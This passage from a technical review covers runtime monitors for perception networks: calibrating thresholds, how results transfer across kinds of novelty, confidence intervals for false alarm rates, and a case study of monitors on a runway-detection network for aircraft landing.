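As when building a box, many frames from a few drives are worth far fewer calibration inputs than the number of frames. One remedy is to calibrate on one value per recording. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the largest relevant distance within each recording. An activation monitor would use the highest score from each familiar drive. The guarantee then limits the share of drives with any false alarm, which is much stronger than a limit per frame. It also needs far more data, since even a 10% limit takes nine drives and a 1% limit takes 99.

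A single threshold may not suit a whole recording. *ReAP* (2026), which monitors robots for failures, notes that scores can vary between phases of a run even when the run succeeds, and calibrates thresholds that change with time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does something similar and limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm. The limit is guaranteed only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold for tasks the robot has never done. In the experiments, the scores of successful runs stayed similar on unseen tasks, but this does not guarantee the same result on other tasks.

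Changing conditions can raise false alarms sharply. Ferreira and colleagues tested the box monitor and four others in 38 experiments. They scored the monitors on whether they flagged wrong predictions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, the box monitor averaged 0.71 when the novel images showed new classes, and 0.51 when they were familiar images with changes such as brightness, blur or contrast. It still had the best average rank of the five monitors on the altered images, but it flagged many that the network had classified correctly. An engineer should therefore repeat the calibration when the camera, the season or the route changes, and treat a lasting rise in the alarm rate as a sign that the old threshold no longer applies.

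### Testing on other kinds of novelty

The Gaussian monitor that Azeem and colleagues tuned on photographs shows how badly a setting can transfer. It detected 99% of photographs and 99% of textures, which it hadn't seen during tuning. But it flagged 28.6% of noisy digits and 20.1% of blurred ones, compared with 28.9% of ordinary digits. So it was no better than chance on noise and worse than chance on blur. (Some of these digits may have been easy for the network, in which case accepting them did no harm.)

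Tuning on a different kind of novelty also changed which monitor did best. When the researchers tuned on Japanese characters instead of photographs, the box monitor beat the other three on noisy digits and most other distortions, although it had been far behind the Gaussian monitor on these after tuning on photographs. Good results on one kind of novelty are therefore weak evidence about another. The inputs held back for the final test should contain a different kind of novelty from the tuning inputs, such as unfamiliar weather if the tuning used new objects.

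The final test should also run on the hardware the system will use. In the same study, one version of the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 100% for colour-inverted digits on a graphics processor and 12% on an ordinary processor. The two processors' numbers differed by at most about one millionth, but the standard routine that estimates correlations between neurons greatly amplified the difference.

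### How many test inputs are enough?

Low false alarm rates take a lot of test data to confirm. Suppose a monitor flags 6 of 1,000 familiar test inputs. Azeem and colleagues compute confidence intervals with the usual formula

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the measured rate and n here is the number of test inputs. It gives 0.1% to 1.1%. With so few alarms the formula is rough, and an exact calculation gives 0.2% to 1.3%, or between about 240 and 1,400 false alarms an hour at 30 frames a second. If the monitor flags none of the 1,000, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is plainly wrong. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 320 false alarms an hour. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent familiar inputs without a single alarm.

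Published comparisons of detectors also rely on estimated false alarm rates, which may be too low. Novello and colleagues recomputed the AUROC of 18 detectors on a standard benchmark, lowering each score enough to be 99% sure that the false alarm rates behind it were not underestimated. Most scores fell by one to two percentage points. Before this adjustment, the five best detectors for near novelty on CIFAR-100 were within 0.7 points of one another. All the detectors were tested on the same images, so their ranking may be more reliable than the individual scores, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is a poor reason to choose one over another.

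### A case study in landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues applied much of this procedure to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They specified the range of positions and angles from which an aircraft may approach, and found that only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images fell within it. They removed the rest before training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, under a strict standard for how precisely it had to locate the runway.

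The paper tests three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified range, the second checks four image properties, such as brightness, and the third is a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output. The paper reports results as shares of all images, which the table shows converted to false alarm and detection rates. An alarm counts as a detection if the network was wrong and as a false alarm if it was right.

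| Monitor | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Box | 8% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 39% | 48% | 24% |

The box monitor did best but missed four errors in five. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct results. Random alarms would be right 20% of the time on these images, so the position and image checks did barely better than chance.

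The box monitor's false alarm rate is also less certain than it would be with the same number of independent images. If the images were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. If the monitor gave the same result for every image of a given runway, the effective sample size would be 79, the number of runways, and the margin would be about 6 points.

The ranking changed when the researchers distorted the images. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images, and the image check rejected all of them. The box monitor flagged only 6% of the network's errors, but 46% of its correct results. It probably missed so many errors because it reads the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway. But the image check was overcautious. Under the mildest noise, it rejected almost every image,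 although the network was still right on 68% of them.

Dario and colleagues judge that these monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.
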